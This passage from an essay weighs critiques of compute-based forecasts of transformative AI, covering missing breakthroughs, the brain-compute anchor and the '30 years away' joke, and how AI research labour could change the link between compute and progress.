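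The defense therefore doesn't answer the critique for truly fixed delays. These matter more for transformative AI than for AI capability alone, because AI has to change the world to count as transformative. In 2023 Davidson guessed that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Even if that AI was aligned with human aims, he expected the world to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. A compute-based forecast might date the capability correctly but predict its effects years too early.

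### A missing breakthrough may be the true limit

Yudkowsky argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a reliable graph, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin a forecast.

Yudkowsky's best example comes from just before the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The winning Netflix Prize entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. A team today might train one much larger model instead, but according to Yudkowsky, wider neural networks didn't help much at the time and deeper ones didn't work. A company with a thousand times as many chips would have had no good way to use them. He also calculated that Cotra's rate of progress implied that someone using 2006 methods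 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Methods that stop improving with scale might not reach that level with any amount of compute.

The defense would have to rely again on premise 3, that compute can help produce ideas. Cheaper experiments do help researchers find good methods, but a company can't schedule a conceptual breakthrough. Even if the bitter lesson is right about which kinds of ideas succeed, it can't be used to predict when they will appear. Forecasters can allow for this, as Cotra did by assigning a 10% chance that all of her compute requirements were far too low. But that number is a judgment about ideas and could not have been derived from records of compute.

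Karnofsky thought that probably no such breakthrough was missing. He didn't expect GPT-3's exact design to produce transformative AI, but he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, with decades left for improvements. Deep learning had been the main source of AI breakthroughs for nearly ten years, and researchers had taken neural networks seriously for most of the field's history. He suggested that earlier paradigms may have changed more often because they were producing less progress.

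The record since 2021 favors Karnofsky on this point. Yudkowsky suspected that enlarging the GPT design and training it in the same way would stop producing improvements at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Developers have gone far beyond that level, partly by adding new kinds of training. His exact prediction is therefore untested, but the additions didn't require a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten finds only two sharp changes of pace in the whole history, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. It does not consider the 2024 change large enough to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

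AI systems may still be missing something, such as the ability to learn from experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game, and reported that AI systems struggled to learn this way. Sutton considers this ability essential and doubts that language models will acquire it. However, according to Globaia's summary, METR's November assessment of Anthropic found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. METR added that it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times and might have overlooked some.

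This evidence makes it less likely that a necessary breakthrough is missing, at least in the near future, but it doesn't strengthen the defense's answer to the critique. The current approach may be sufficient because researchers had already made the necessary discoveries, not because compute can produce such discoveries whenever developers need them.

### Forecasts from brain compute have always put AI a few decades away

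The writer Charles Platt joked that every AI forecast puts strong AI 30 years after the forecast is made. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge cited the joke in a 1993 speech that predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years." Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, 30 years later. Yudkowsky suspected that this pattern arises because forecasters adjust their uncertain numbers until the answer sounds reasonable.

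Yudkowsky also thought the comparison with the brain was flawed in itself. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because AI systems and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they don't know how brains or AI systems use it.

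Premise 4 answers the argument about watts well. Karnofsky wrote that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had systematically improved as it used more power for computation, if its abilities had roughly matched those of insects when its power use matched theirs, and if no better measure had been available. Compute comes much closer to meeting these conditions. Well before his 1988 forecast, Hans Moravec had argued that computing power mattered. Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* describes an early essay in which Moravec estimated that the human optic nerve was more than a million times as fast as the computers then at Stanford, and gave this gap as a reason for the field's disappointing progress.

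The charge of bias is harder to judge. People tested Platt's joke against a collection of past forecasts, and an ordinary trend line suggested that a forecast made in 2020 should have been more than 30 years out. Arbitrarily dropping all dates later than 2100 improved the fit and left a median of 25 years. Karnofsky also said his own median was 40 years away, while some people using the same report had medians of 15 years or less. But he accepted a weaker version of the charge, that forecasters had long been saying "a few decades".

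His main reply was that "a few decades" may have been a good answer. In 1988 most people thought human-level AI was too remote to consider, and Moravec's forecast of 2010 looked impressive by comparison. Yudkowsky was not arguing that AI was far away, either. Alexander (2022) notes in *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

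Forecasts have since stopped following Platt's rule that AI is always 30 years away. Davidson's median in 2023 was 20 years away. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, while Platt's rule would have given 2056. This doesn't prove the new forecasts right.

None of the four premises can rebut the charge of bias, because the charge is about how forecasters choose a compute requirement, not whether compute summarizes investment. The defense can avoid the charge by relying on forecasts that don't use the brain as a reference point. Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses a scaling law instead, and the AI Futures Project uses measured time horizons.

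Moravec and Cotra both forecast compute well but misjudged, in opposite directions, how much of it AI would need. This is a more useful lesson from the history than the supposed 30-year rule. Yudkowsky notes that Moravec expected a supercomputer capable of ten trillion operations a second by 2010, and one arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. Cotra was also close on spending and chip prices, but her date for AI now looks much too late.

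### When compute starts to buy researchers

Skilled researchers are hard to classify as an input that money can or can't buy. A developer can hire them from its rivals, but training new ones takes years, so the field's total supply grows slowly however much developers pay. The defense therefore seems unable to answer the critique that talent is scarce.

AI that can do research would change this, because developers could then get more talent by buying more chips. A comment on Epoch AI's compute-based framework points out that people take a long time to learn a skill, whereas once developers work out how to teach it to AI, every copy has it. It compares ten million AI workers, about as many as Barnett thought the world's hardware could run in 2023, with at most 300,000 human researchers in machine learning.

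This should then strengthen the defense, because money could buy an input that it couldn't buy before. But it would also change how compute relates to capability. Suppose all ten million AI workers joined the 300,000 humans, increasing research labor about 34-fold, while the compute for experiments stayed the same. With the weight of 0.55 that Tadepalli gives labor, software progress would become about seven times as fast. If researchers and experiments are useful only in nearly fixed proportions, it would hardly speed up. A forecaster can't tell from past growth in compute which of these to expect.

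Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI that improves its own algorithms would soon run short of compute for experiments. It concludes that there is a good chance a shortage wouldn't slow progress until late in the process. If so, capability could rise very quickly while the number of chips stayed the same. A graph of developers' compute would then show almost no sign of the rise, even if they could buy everything they needed.

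The defense therefore works only if developers can buy the input within the forecast period, and if another dollar of compute contributes about as much to progress as it did in the years used to fit the trend, allowing for diminishing returns that the trend already includes. For human researchers, the obstacle is time, because no salary can produce thousands of experienced people by next year. Once AI can do the research, that obstacle mostly disappears, but the old relationship between compute and progress no longer holds.
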